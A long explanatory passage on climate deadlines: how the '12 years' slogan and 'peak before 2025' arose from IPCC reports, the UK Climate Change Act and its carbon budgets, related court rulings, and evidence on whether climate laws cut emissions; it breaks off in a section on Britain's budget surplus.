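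Some reporters kept the qualifications. Chestney and Chung (2018), writing for Reuters, put both the range and the condition in their first sentence. But *The Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Live Science's *Are We Really Running Out of Time to Stop Climate Change?* reports that *Vox* also gave the world twelve years to limit "devastating" warming, and that *Smithsonian* called the report a 12-year ultimatum. *The Guardian*'s headline gives no range or probability, and it omits the condition that the milestone applies only if the world wants to stay within 1.5°C. It also adds the word "catastrophe" and doesn't make clear whether the world has to act during the twelve years or can wait until they end.

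*Dire New UN Climate Change Report Says Earth Has 12 Years* (Dengler, 2018) gave the 2030–2052 range in the text under that headline. It also described the IPCC as "highly confident" that the world would reach 1.5°C in those years. In its summary, the IPCC expressed "high confidence" only that this was *likely*, which is a weaker claim.

Campaigners did not always simplify more than journalists did. Climate Action Network's *Overview briefing on the IPCC Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C*, written for a coalition of environmental groups, still gave a range, rounded to 2030–2050. Live Science found that the organisers of the Global Climate Strike and the Sunrise Movement, an American youth group, rarely predicted doomsday and mostly wrote about long-term change.

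Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez gave the most extreme version in a January 2019 interview, when she said younger people felt that the world would end in twelve years if nobody dealt with climate change. Her version left out the 45% cut and replaced half a degree of warming with the end of the world. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders told voters that they had less than 11 years to move the energy system off fossil fuels and leave the planet "healthy and habitable", according to Inside Climate News' *What Does ’12 Years to Act on Climate Change’ (Now 11 Years)*. He still treated the years as a period for action, but he enlarged the task from roughly halving emissions to replacing the energy system, and made a habitable planet depend on it. Even the Columbia Journalism Review, in an article criticising climate coverage, wrote that the world had "a mere 12 years" to slash emissions or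 face a calamitous future.

Scott Denning, an atmospheric scientist at Colorado State University, told Inside Climate News that each simplification seemed reasonable by itself. Scientists work out how much heat people can tolerate, how much CO2 would cause it, and how much fuel would release that CO2. Then they look for a realistic "glide path" to zero emissions. Someone summarises the result as cutting emissions by half in a decade, and someone else shortens that to "12 years left". Denning thought the phrase was partly true, but that it suggested people could carry on as normal for eleven years and then the world would end.

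Commentators disagree about which statement the slogan came from. Asayama and colleagues trace it to the forecast, which gave a range of 12 to 34 years from 2018. Live Science and Inside Climate News trace it to the 45% milestone. The headlines fit either account, but the press release makes the milestone somewhat more likely. Both statements contain the year 2030, which is close to a coincidence. The overlap probably helped the slogan last, because anyone who checked the summary would find the year in two places.

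### A lead author's correction

In October 2018, Myles Allen spent several days explaining to government delegates what the report could and could not claim about how close the world was to 1.5°C of warming. Six months later, after speaking to teenagers on climate strike in Oxford, he argued in *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019) that both readings of the slogan were misleading. He did so even though he supported the strikes and knew that opponents of climate policy would seize on any scientist who criticised a slogan.

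Allen went through the arithmetic to counter the idea that chaos would begin after twelve years. His best estimate was that warming would reach 1.5°C around 2040. For it to do so by 2030, warming must already have reached 1.2°C and be rising by 0.25°C a decade, so that the remaining 0.3°C would take twelve years. Both figures were within the range of uncertainty, so 2030 was possible. Allen pointed out that another quarter of a degree, about as much as the world had warmed since the 1990s, would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers on strike, and he asked what they would think then.

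Allen rejected the idea that people had twelve years in which to act. In the scenarios behind the 2030 milestone, emissions have already halved by that year, and even then the chance of staying below 1.5°C is only between one in two and two in three. So people had to act immediately, and they might still fail. But Allen also rejected the conclusion that it would be too late if emissions had not halved by 2030. Each year without cuts adds another 40 billion tonnes of CO2 that today's teenagers may have to remove from the air. He put the cost of removal at £150 to £500 a tonne, plus the cost of disposal. At £200 a tonne, removing each year's emissions would cost £8 trillion. Describing delay as a growing debt, rather than setting a deadline, avoids implying that further effort is pointless after a certain date.

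Allen's best estimate of when warming would reach 1.5°C has not held up. In March 2023, Hoesung Lee, then chair of the IPCC, expected it to happen "sometime in this decade" if current patterns of consumption and production continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World on ‘thin ice’* (2023). The latest annual update also gives a date of about 2030. At 0.2°C a decade, warming would have risen from 1.0°C in 2017 to about 1.16°C in 2025, but the update puts it at 1.37°C. The difference comes partly from the revised nineteenth-century baseline and partly from faster warming.

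So a year that was at the edge of the likely range in 2018 is now close to the central estimate. The people who said "twelve years" were roughly right about the temperature, if that was what they meant, but the evidence they had didn't support such a precise date. The revision does not affect Allen's argument about what happens when warming reaches 1.5°C. At the same 2023 launch, Aditi Mukherji, one of the scientists, said 1.5°C was not "a cliff that we all fall off".

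### The case for a simple date

Lini Wollenberg, a climate researcher at the University of Vermont, acknowledged to Live Science that 2030 was partly arbitrary and could have been 2020, 2012 or 2016. Researchers had chosen it because it seemed to allow emissions to decline without unbearable costs or too much reliance on removing carbon later. But she defended public figures who used the slogan, because she did not think it would work to explain to the public how a 4% cut every year compares with a 7% cut that starts later. She blamed politicians who oversimplified less than those who did nothing.

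In September 2019, the climate economist Gernot Wagner and the engineer Constantine Samaras made a more practical case in *The New York Times*. Their article, *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, called the deadline "entirely wrong, and oh so right". They agreed that it was much too precise, because it had lost the words "about" and "around". But they thought ten to twelve years was a good length for a plan, short enough to focus attention and long enough to change whole systems. Cars on American roads were on average about 12 years old, and a car sold in 2020 could still be running in 2040. Power plants last much longer. A government that wants different machines in use in 2030 therefore has to change what people buy well before then, regardless of how much the planet has warmed.

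Other scientists defended the date and criticised the slogan. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at UCLA, told Inside Climate News that the 2030 target was useful because it showed how much the next decade mattered. He objected to treating those twelve years as the line between an existential crisis and safety, because it played down existing risks and made anything short of complete victory look worthless. He thought the line could also be too lenient, since it might already be too late for parts of the ice sheets. Michael Mann of Pennsylvania State University thought the science behind 2030 was clear, and blamed the confusion on people who presented a timetable for cutting emissions as a threshold for disaster. Drew Shindell, a lead author of the 2018 report, considered the mid-century date for reaching net zero more important than 2030.

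Almost everyone here agrees that 2030 is a milestone rather than a cliff edge. They disagree about whether a politician can use the date to mobilise people without most of them hearing "cliff edge". Katharine Mach, another of the report's lead authors, thought the attempt had already failed. She told Live Science that the date had acquired "an absoluteness" in public debate that the science did not support.

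### The argument against deadlines

Asayama and colleagues published their argument in August 2019, when the slogan was at its height. They saw the deadline as the result of translating danger into a temperature, then into a carbon budget, and finally into time. Two research institutions, Concordia University in Canada and the Mercator Research Institute in Germany, ran online clocks that counted down to when the budget would run out. Asayama and his colleagues understood the appeal, since time is easier to grasp than tonnes, but they expected several kinds of harm.

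Governments might extend the deadline, for instance by counting a later return to the temperature limit as success. A riskier way to gain time is solar geoengineering, which reflects sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. This could hold the temperature steady while CO2 kept building up. Unless carbon was removed on a large scale, governments would have to keep extending the deadline indefinitely.

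This prediction had an early test at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021. The draft decision tied the 45% cut to limiting warming to 1.5°C "by 2100". Allen (2021), in *“1.5 °C by 2100” in the draft decision text*, objected that the 2018 report did not support this. If only the temperature in 2100 counts, emissions need not fall at all before 2030, provided that someone removes enormous amounts of CO2 late in the century. One of the report's four illustrative pathways works roughly like that. Under that wording, nobody could tell until after 2100 whether governments had kept their promise. Allen proposed replacing "by 2100" with "with no or limited overshoot". The final decision contained neither phrase. The draft may have been an attempt at an extension or just careless wording, so it supports the prediction only weakly. Governments' actions as the budget ran down are a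 much better test.

Asayama and colleagues also feared emergency politics. Parliaments, cities and universities had begun to declare climate emergencies within months of the 2018 report. Asayama and colleagues pointed out that a call for emergency action does not specify the action, and warned that in the worst case someone could take over the language to justify geoengineering or more authoritarian government. The declarations had already happened when they wrote, so only the takeover was a prediction. Readers can check whether any government has used a declaration this way, but finding none would not refute them, because they claimed only that it could happen.

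Their warning about crying wolf is easier to test. They expected the date to pass without a visible disaster because climate damage is more likely to be gradual and intermittent. 2030 hasn't arrived, but shorter deadlines have expired. In 2024 the UN's climate chief gave humanity two years "to save the world", according to Kinnard, Borenstein and Keaten in *UN climate chief presses for faster action*. Researchers can compare trust in scientists before and after such dates.

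Critics made the accusation before any deadline had passed. In 2019 a BBC article argued that governments had to take the decisive political steps by the end of 2020 if emissions were to fall 45% by 2030. *Twelve Years To Save the World?*, published by the conservative American site The Western Journal, mocked this as twelve years shrinking to 18 months. The two numbers are compatible, since the 18 months were for passing policies and the twelve years for the resulting cuts. The Western Journal article is evidence that opponents found deadlines easy to ridicule, but not evidence about whether anyone else lost trust.

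Asayama and colleagues also feared that success would be judged by a single number, and that governments would neglect whether their policies were fair or sustainable. This is the least secure step in their argument, because they based it on the psychological research about people short of time, which may not apply to governments. It is also hard to test, because unfair climate policies existed before the slogan, and a researcher would have to show that the deadline made them worse.

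Finally, they predicted that the alarm would mostly reach people who were already worried and put off everyone else, making it harder to agree on policies that survive a change of government. Surveys can test this prediction.

They concluded that deadlines are "ineffectual and self-defeating", and that the IPCC should publicly challenge the slogan. Their verdict on deadlines is stronger than their premises support, since most of those describe only what might happen. They also did not try to measure the benefits of deadlines, although they acknowledged that the sense of urgency had helped produce a youth movement. Their demand on the IPCC also assumes that an institution whose work enables a misleading slogan has a duty to correct it, which no later event can confirm or refute. They complained that the IPCC and most climate scientists had kept silent, though Allen had already spoken up in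 an article they cite. Other IPCC authors criticised the slogan in interviews later that year, but as individuals.

### "Peak before 2025"

In April 2022 the IPCC published its next major report on cutting emissions. According to Climate Foresight's *Global media reactions to the IPCC’s mitigation report*, government delegates and scientists had argued over the summary online for more than 150 hours, the longest approval session in the IPCC's history, and finished about 40 hours late. In the summary's pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C, greenhouse gas emissions peak between 2020 and "at the latest before 2025".

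Most news outlets took this to mean that emissions could keep rising until 2025. Several of the scientists involved told reporters that this reading was wrong, according to The ASEAN Post's *Climate Change: Key UN Finding Misinterpreted*. Glen Peters, a lead author from the CICERO research centre in Oslo, admitted that the text gave that impression and called the wording "unfortunate".

The year 2025 appears because the models calculate emissions in five-year steps, giving figures for 2020 and 2025 but not for the years between. According to Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London, another lead author, emissions are lower in 2025 than in 2020 in every scenario compatible with 1.5°C or 2°C. If a model gives 55 billion tonnes for 2020 and 48 billion for 2025, emissions may have fallen steadily from 2020, or risen to 56 billion in 2021 and then dropped sharply. The model's figures fit both paths,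 so its users can say only that emissions peaked before 2025. But if emissions rose until 2025, they would end up above 55 billion tonnes, which contradicts the model's figure of 48 billion. The popular reading was therefore incompatible with the scenarios behind the sentence.

The time steps explain why the authors named 2025 rather than 2022 or 2023, but not why the summary seemed to offer three more years. Most of the models had emissions peaking in 2020, but the pandemic delayed the report by about a year, and by the time it came out that peak was in the past. Edward Byers, a contributing author, said the summary could not simply say emissions should already have peaked, because governments had to agree to the text and it was not supposed to prescribe policy. Delegates discussed "now" and "immediately" at length, and some objected that these words would soon be out of date and mean nothing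 to a later reader. Byers disagreed and would have preferred "immediately".

Kaisa Kosonen of Greenpeace worried that governments would start to treat a peak in emissions by 2025 as a benchmark. The UN climate secretariat did something close to that in its explainer on the Paris Agreement, turning a description of what happens in the models into the instruction that emissions "must peak before 2025". The IPCC's press office had done the same in 2018 with the 45% cut.

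## How net-zero pathways became legal dates

Since 2008, parliaments have written modelled dates for cutting emissions into law, most often 2050, and judges have ruled on whether those dates are good enough. These laws are binding, unlike a press office's statement that emissions "must" fall by a certain year. How far such a law can be relied on depends partly on how the modellers arrived at the year.

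### From a temperature limit to a year

Climate economists use integrated assessment models, computer models that combine energy, land use and the economy with a simplified climate. The user sets a warming limit, often as a carbon budget, and supplies assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of each technology. The model calculates the cheapest set of investments over the century that keeps warming within the limit. The resulting pathway includes emissions in 2030 and the year they reach net zero. Many of these models in effect assume a single planner who governs the world, knows future costs and cuts emissions wherever that is cheapest.

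The dates depend heavily on how much carbon the planner may remove from the air later. The IPCC's 2021 budget allows 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. If emissions fall in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year, they have to reach zero in about 2044 to stay within it. If the planner may emit 700 billion tonnes and remove 200 billion later in the century, emissions don't have to reach zero until about 2053, nine years later. The temperature limit for 2100 is the same in both cases, but in the second the world exceeds it by about 0.09°C before the removals bring the temperature back down.

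The discount rate affects how far emissions in the model temporarily exceed the budget. It is the percentage by which a future cost counts for less with each year of delay. Seen from 2020, a cost of $300 in 2080 counts as $16 at a rate of 5% and as $91 at 2%. At the higher rate, paying someone to remove a tonne in 2080 looks cheaper than most cuts today, so the model replaces some early cuts with later removal. In *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (2019), Johannes Emmerling and colleagues found that, for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, lowering the rate from 5% to 2% reduced the temporary excess over the budget from 46% to 16%. It also raised the model's carbon price for today from $21 to $55 a tonne. Choosing the rate is partly an ethical judgment about how much the costs of later generations should count.

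The 2030 milestone varies widely among the four pathways used as illustrations in the IPCC's 2018 report, though all four have warming at or below 1.5°C in 2100. One pathway uses no bioenergy with carbon capture, which means burning plants for energy and burying the CO2. Its CO2 emissions in 2030 are 58% below the 2010 level. The pathway that relies on the technique most removes almost 1,200 billion tonnes of CO2 with it by 2100, and its emissions in 2030 are 4% above the 2010 level. The well-known 45% cut comes from a group of pathways that excludes this last one because it overshoots 1.5°C by too much.

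Two years before Allen objected to "1.5 °C by 2100", Joeri Rogelj and seven colleagues criticised strategies built around that year. According to Dunning, in *Shifting the focus of climate-change strategies may benefit younger generations*, they argued that such strategies leave later generations with both the climate risk and the costs. They proposed that modellers first choose the peak temperature and when it should occur, treat net-zero CO2 as the main milestone, and only then decide whether to lower the temperature. This would make the value judgements visible to politicians, though it would not remove them.

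The warming given for a pathway is also only a central estimate. Rogelj, in *Overconfidence in overshoot*, points out that even pathways with "no or limited overshoot" have about a one-in-six chance of reaching 2°C. Returning to 1.5°C from there would require removing about 1,100 billion tonnes of CO2, compared with 220 billion to reverse an overshoot of 0.1°C.

### The energy agency's roadmap and its revision

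In May 2021 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries, published a roadmap called *Net Zero by 2050*. The British government, which hosted that year's COP, had asked for it. The IEA used its own detailed models of the energy system but worked backwards in the same way, starting from an even chance of staying below 1.5°C with no overshoot, which meant the same budget of about 500 billion tonnes. The roadmap required energy and industry to reach net zero in 2050.

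From there it derived more than 400 milestones. Emissions from energy and industry had to fall from 34 billion tonnes in 2020 to 21 billion in 2030. Governments and companies would approve no new oil and gas fields beyond those committed as of 2021. Carmakers would stop selling new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, and emissions from the world's electricity generation would reach net zero by 2040.

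The IEA revised the roadmap in September 2023. Emissions had risen since the first edition, to 37 billion tonnes in 2022, although solar power and electric cars had grown about as fast as the 2021 pathway required. The new pathway still reached net zero in 2050, but it allowed 24 billion tonnes in 2030, and warming now peaked just below 1.6°C around 2040 before falling back below 1.5°C by 2100. The IEA kept the date by relaxing its original condition. Asayama and colleagues had predicted this kind of extension, but by politicians rather than modellers.

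The revision also made the end of the pathway more believable, although the start had slipped. In the 2021 edition, technologies not yet on the market delivered nearly half of the emission cuts in 2050. Two years later, their share had fallen to about 35% because several of them had gone on sale.

### One date in law

Britain had written a 2050 target into law well before the roadmap. The Climate Change Act 2008, which Parliament passed by 463 votes to five, required emissions in 2050 to be at least 80% below their 1990 level. It was the world's first national framework law on climate change, according to Kerr and Henry's *The United Kingdom Climate Change Act*.

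The 80% target was a backcast, worked out backward from a temperature goal. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts set up by the Act, explained the calculation in its first report in December 2008. The Committee judged that global emissions had to roughly halve by 2050 to keep warming close to 2°C. Dividing the remaining emissions equally among the expected 2050 population gave a little over two tonnes per person, which meant a cut of about 80% for Britain. Equal emissions per person is one of several ideas of fairness, and climate modelling can't determine which one to use.

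A 2050 target alone requires little action from a minister in 2008, so the Act adds interim limits. Section 4, headed *Carbon budgets*, obliges the secretary of state to set an emissions limit for every five-year period from 2008 and to keep the country within it. Apart from the first three, each limit must be set by 30 June of the twelfth year before its period begins. These British budgets have little in common with the remaining carbon budget except the name. They are legal caps on all greenhouse gases, measured in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, and they are derived from a path to the 2050 target rather than from a British share of the world's remaining tonnes.

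Before setting a budget, the government must ask the Committee for advice, which has to take into account science, technology, the economy and public finances. Ministers may reject the advice, but the Act then requires them to publish their reasons. No government has yet rejected the advice when setting a budget, according to *Q&A*, an explainer on the latest budget (Evans, 2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, has used the Act as a case study for AI regulation.

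The Act also lets ministers change the 2050 percentage by order if climate science, or international law or policy, has developed significantly. After the IPCC's report on 1.5°C, the government asked the Committee to review the target, and the Committee recommended net zero by 2050. It estimated the annual cost in 2050 at 1–2% of GDP, the same range that Parliament had accepted in 2008 for the 80% target. In June 2019 ministers used their power to replace "80%" with "100%" in a one-page order, which the Commons approved without a vote.

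The British target is stricter than the global milestone that inspired it because it covers all greenhouse gases together. In the IPCC's pathways, only CO2 reaches net zero around 2050, and the other gases follow a decade or more later, if at all.

The table shows the limits so far. The first four come from the National Audit Office, and the last column shows each limit divided by five.

| Period | Became law | Limit (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Per year |
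|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 2009 | 3,018 | 604 |
| 2013–2017 | 2009 | 2,782 | 556 |
| 2018–2022 | 2009 | 2,544 | 509 |
| 2023–2027 | 2011 | 1,950 | 390 |
| 2028–2032 | 2016 | 1,725 | 345 |
| 2033–2037 | 2021 | 965 | 193 |
| 2038–2042 | 2026 | 535 | 107 |

The sharp drop after 2032 comes from the 2019 amendment. Evans explains that only the sixth and seventh budgets follow the path to net zero, while the earlier ones were on a path to an 80% cut in emissions. These two also include international flights and shipping, so they are tighter than they look in the table.

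### The Act in late 2026

Britain met its first three budgets and is now in the fourth year of the fourth. On 2 June 2026 Miliband (2026), then energy secretary, laid the seventh budget before Parliament at the level the Committee had recommended, about 87% below 1990. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reports that the Commons approved it on 24 June by 238 votes to 94. Other sources date the 87% cut to 2040, the midpoint of the budget period. Neither year is exact, because the law limits total emissions over the five years, not emissions in any single year. The government must still produce a plan for meeting the budget, which it has promised "as soon as is reasonably practicable", according to its page *Carbon budgets* (2016), updated in July.

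The Committee and the government work back from the same date, but the government puts the net investment at about 1.2% of GDP a year and the Committee puts it at 0.2%. Evans gives two main reasons for the gap. The Committee expects technology to get cheaper faster, and it counts on people changing their diets and flying less than they otherwise would. The government relies much less on behaviour change, so its pathway needs more of the expensive technologies that remove CO2 from the air.

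The Act no longer has the near-unanimous support it had in 2008. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, pledged to repeal it if her party wins a majority. Ward (2025) criticises the plan in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Reform UK also wants to abandon the 2050 goal. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a repeal motion by the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie for 2 September, but it was never debated. The Liberal Democrat MP Heylings, who attacks the motion in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*, says the Conservatives dropped it the night before. She suggests they did so because backbenchers move such motions and Bowie had just joined the shadow cabinet.

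In November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the COP in Turkey that Britain remained committed to net zero by 2050, according to LBC's *Burnham commits to 2050 net zero target*. The same month, MPs on the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee told the government to act on its commitments for 2035 and beyond, and to close the gap to its 2030 pledge. The Act and all seven budgets remain in force, but the Act's survival may depend on the next general election.

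### Dates and budgets in court

The Act sets no fine for missing a budget. Courts enforce it through judicial review, checking whether ministers followed the law, and they have done so years before the budgets in question came due. Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and others twice won High Court rulings that a government plan for meeting future budgets was unlawful. In 2022 the judge found that the minister had approved the plan without knowing how much each policy would contribute. In 2024 another judge found that the next plan wrongly assumed every policy would achieve its full emissions cuts. Both judges ruled on the quality of the plans and left the target itself to Parliament. The government published a third plan in October 2025.

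In March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the target in the country's 2019 climate law. The law required a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 but set out very little for the years after that. The judges turned to an estimate by the government's environmental advisers, who put Germany's share of the global carbon budget, based on population, at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. The emissions the law allowed until 2030 would use up most of that share.

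The court concluded that the law would leave so much of the burden until after 2030 that people might then face drastic restrictions on their freedom. It considered the budget too uncertain to serve as an exact limit and did not strike down the 2030 target. It ordered the legislature to set out, by the end of 2022, how emissions would fall after 2030. Parliament acted within two months of the ruling's publication and went further than the court required. It raised the 2030 cut to 65%, added a cut of 88% by 2040 and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

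In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland*, decided in April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to the right to private and family life. An association of older Swiss women, who face a higher risk of dying in heatwaves, complained that their government was doing too little. Sixteen of the seventeen judges agreed and held that a state must set a timetable for carbon neutrality along with a carbon budget or an equivalent measure, adopt interim targets, keep them up to date and act in good time. The state has wide discretion over how to meet such targets but much less over whether to set them.

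The Swiss government had argued that no established method exists for calculating a national carbon budget, but the judges cited a calculation. Assuming equal emissions per person from 2020, Switzerland had 440 million tonnes left to emit for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C. Under its planned cuts, it would use up that budget around 2033, or by 2030 if the budget was set for an 83% chance. The judges thus used an exhaustion date, stated with its probability, as evidence in a human-rights case that a country's compliance dates were too lax. The judgment had less immediate effect than the German one, as both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared within weeks that the country was already doing enough.

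In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion at the request of the General Assembly. It treated 1.5°C as the agreed primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, and held that each country's national plan must reflect its highest possible ambition and that the plans together must be capable of achieving the goal. A state that fails to act with due diligence may be committing an internationally wrongful act. The opinion isn't binding, and it sets no year by which any particular country must reach net zero. It makes the temperature limit firmer in law, but the date that follows from that limit is still open to dispute. According to Evans, a British group called Carbon Reckoning has already begun to dispute it, writing to Miliband in May 2026 that an 87% cut by 2040 falls short of the country's international obligations.

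### Whether climate laws cut emissions

Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, compared 133 countries over 1999–2016, during which time 1,092 laws on cutting emissions were in play. Their "laws" include government orders as well as acts of parliament, and most deal with a single sector such as energy. In simplified form, they estimated

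log(CO2 ÷ GDP) = a × recent laws + b × older laws + controls + country effect + year effect

where recent laws are up to three years old. The country effect absorbs whatever stays constant about a country, such as how sunny it is, and the year effect absorbs whatever changes everywhere at once, such as the falling price of solar panels. The controls include income, trade, the business cycle and the weather.

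Each law was associated with a 0.78% fall in CO2 per unit of GDP during its first three years and a 1.79% fall after that. A country with ten laws more than three years old would therefore emit about 16% less per unit of GDP than it would without them. Acts of parliament accounted for nearly all of this reduction, and government orders had no significant effect. Enforcement also mattered, since the long-term effect of a law was 2.43% where the rule of law was strongest and 0.27% where it was weakest.

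Together, the laws lowered global CO2 emissions in 2016 by an estimated 5.9 billion tonnes, or about 15%. Over the whole period, they cut 38 billion tonnes, roughly one year of emissions, which offset only about a third of the growth since 1999.

It is less certain that the laws *caused* the fall. A country whose voters are turning against coal may both pass climate laws and burn less coal for that reason, and neither the country effect nor the year effect removes that change. Eskander and Fankhauser think the variety and timing of the laws make a spurious correlation unlikely. Their argument is plausible, but it isn't a test. Their model also gives a framework act with a 2050 target the same weight as a biodiesel rule, so it can't show what the date adds.

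In *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026) counted 3,917 policies in 43 countries from 2000 to 2022 and asked whether policies had more effect in countries with a long-term target. Across all countries, each policy was associated with a fall of about 0.06% in CO2 per unit of GDP. The fall was about 0.15% in countries with an absolute target measured against 1990, and about 0.08% in countries with a target relative to economic output or to a projection. Without an absolute target, the effect of a policy was indistinguishable from zero.

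This is the best statistical evidence that a target makes other policies work better. But most countries with 1990-based targets took them on under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that bound mainly richer countries, so some of the apparent effect may come from being a richer country rather than from having a target. Too few countries had net-zero targets or independent advisory bodies, the two most distinctive features of the British model, for long enough to isolate the effect of either.

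Arvanitopoulos and colleagues credit all the policies with 3.1 billion tonnes of avoided emissions in 2022, about half of what Eskander and Fankhauser found for 2016, though in fewer countries. Stechemesser, Menicacci and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller reduction. They searched for sudden drops in emissions in particular sectors of 41 countries, compared with the same sectors elsewhere, and checked whether a policy change came shortly before. Of 1,500 policies, they identified 63 successful interventions, which together cut emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. Their method supports stronger claims about cause, but it misses any law that works gradually, as a framework law would. The true effect probably lies between these estimates.

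Carbon Brief's *Guest post* estimates that laws account for about 1.3 of the 1.5 billion tonnes by which the G7 countries' annual emissions fell between 1999 and 2019. The estimate uses Eskander and Fankhauser's model, so it shares that model's weaknesses and isn't independent confirmation.

To estimate a policy's effect in Britain alone, researchers can compare the country's emissions with those of a "synthetic" Britain, a weighted mix of other countries whose emissions matched Britain's before the policy began. *Unilateral climate policies can substantially reduce national carbon pollution* (Lépissier and Mildenberger, 2021) used this method to study the government's Climate Change Programme of 2001. Bonnet, Hessel and Kadonoff (2026), in a student project to reproduce the study, give its main result as CO2 emissions per person 9.8% lower in 2005 than they would have been without the programme.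 That programme came seven years before the Act and was not backed by a 2050 law. There is only weak evidence on the effect of the Act itself. Shildrick's student thesis, *Did the UK's 2008 Climate Change Act actually work?*, found an effect on transport but none that the method could detect on total CO2.

The thesis may lack the statistical power to find an effect. A more basic difficulty is that a framework law works through other laws. Between 2012 and 2017, coal's share of British electricity fell from 40% to 7%, while a tax on the carbon from power stations rose from about £5 to £18 a tonne. The tax was the visible cause of the fall, but perhaps no chancellor would have kept it without legally binding budgets to meet. A regression on emissions can't settle whether that is true.

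LSE's *Impacts of climate framework laws* (2024) draws on 73 interviews with experts in Germany, Ireland and New Zealand. It concludes that such laws strengthened climate governance, political debate and policymaking, but that their effect on emissions is harder to assess. People who work with a law may overrate it, so the interviews are better evidence of how the laws operate than of how much they achieve.

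### Who pays, and when

The main political objection to a date like 2050 is that it lets a government take credit for a promise now and leave the burden of meeting it to its successors. In Britain, the MPs who approved the seventh carbon budget in June 2026 will face at least two general elections before it begins. Rogelj wrote in 2023 that many long-term targets lacked credible plans.

The temptation to postpone action is strong because the costs tend to come first. MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee warned in 2026 that public consent is not guaranteed if people feel the costs early and unevenly while the benefits arrive later, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*. The MPs also thought decisions such as airport expansion made net zero look like a "conditional ambition rather than a binding national obligation". The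 government's reluctance to ask people to fly less also postpones action, since it replaces an unpopular measure today with carbon removal that someone else will have to pay for.

Defenders of the Act can answer that Parliament designed it with this problem in mind. Five-year budgets divide a distant target into nearer ones, and the Committee reports on progress every year. The long notice also suits the slow replacement of machines that Wagner and Samaras described. There is some sign that the design works, since the government estimates that its existing plan for the sixth budget would cut emissions to 84% below 1990 levels by 2040, only three percentage points short of the new target. But the courts have twice found earlier plans of this kind too optimistic or too vague.

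The objection is therefore much stronger against a bare end date than against one with enforceable steps, and the German judges decided something close to this. But steps can also postpone the burden of cutting emissions. The UK Parliament raised the 2050 target in 2019 but left the budgets for 2023–2032 at the levels set for the old target. A government could lawfully allow emissions of 345 million tonnes a year until the end of 2032, and its successor would then have to limit them to 193 million, a cut of 44% from one budget period to the next.

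## What governments and companies did when dated targets came due

When their own climate targets came due, governments and companies mostly did one of four things: they met the target, met it with help from accounting rules or an economic slump, moved or repealed it, or quietly dropped it. Asayama and colleagues had predicted that governments would stretch their deadlines, and Allen had predicted that people who missed one would choose another and carry on. There are examples of both. Judging a case takes time because official emissions figures usually appear a year or more after the target date.

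### The EU's 2020 target

In 2008 the European Union set out to cut its emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020. *Climate Change (Emissions Reduction Targets)(Scotland) Bill* (Kerr 2024), a briefing for the Scottish Parliament, mentions that it succeeded. The EU had passed the target before the pandemic, with emissions in 2019 already about 24% below the 1990 level. The lockdowns in 2020 widened the reduction to about 31%. The EU also had a 2020 target for energy use, but consumption in 2019 was still roughly 3% above it and fell below it only when the lockdowns came.

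To help meet the emissions target, the EU set a fine of €100 for every tonne that power stations and factories emitted without a permit, and gave each member state annual limits on emissions from most other sectors. The EU also had a head start, because much of the heavy industry in its eastern member states had closed in the early 1990s. It met the target at least a year early, which suggests that a 20% cut was not very demanding.

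### Kyoto and the collapse of Soviet industry

The Kyoto Protocol gave 38 industrialised and formerly communist countries emission limits for 2008–2012. The final data came out at the end of 2015, and *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used them to check who had complied. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, 27 kept their domestic emissions within their limits. The other nine, among them Japan, Spain and Switzerland, exceeded theirs by only about 1% of the annual emissions that the treaty capped. They covered the difference with permits and credits from abroad, as the treaty allowed, so all 36 complied. Perlo, in his article on lessons for AI summits, is therefore wrong that many countries fell short of their 2012 targets, although he is right that the treaty failed to stop global emissions from rising.

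As a group, the countries beat their combined limit by 2.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year. Most of that margin had little to do with climate policy. The treaty measured most targets against 1990 emissions, and industry in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours collapsed soon afterwards, leaving them with far more permits than they needed. Shishlov and colleagues put this surplus, called "hot air", at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Generous rules for counting forests and land use lowered the total by another 0.4 billion.

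Shishlov and colleagues stress that neither factor alone made the difference between compliance and failure. Together, though, they total 2.6 billion tonnes, slightly more than the whole margin. The count also leaves out the United States, which never ratified the treaty, and Canada, which announced in December 2011 that it was leaving, with its emissions far above its limit. Including both would have made the margin about 1 billion tonnes smaller.

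### Britain's surplus

Britain's carbon budgets show how meeting one target easily can weaken the next. Under the Climate Change Act, if the country emits less than a five-year budget allows, the government may add the difference to the next budget. This option is meant to reward early action.

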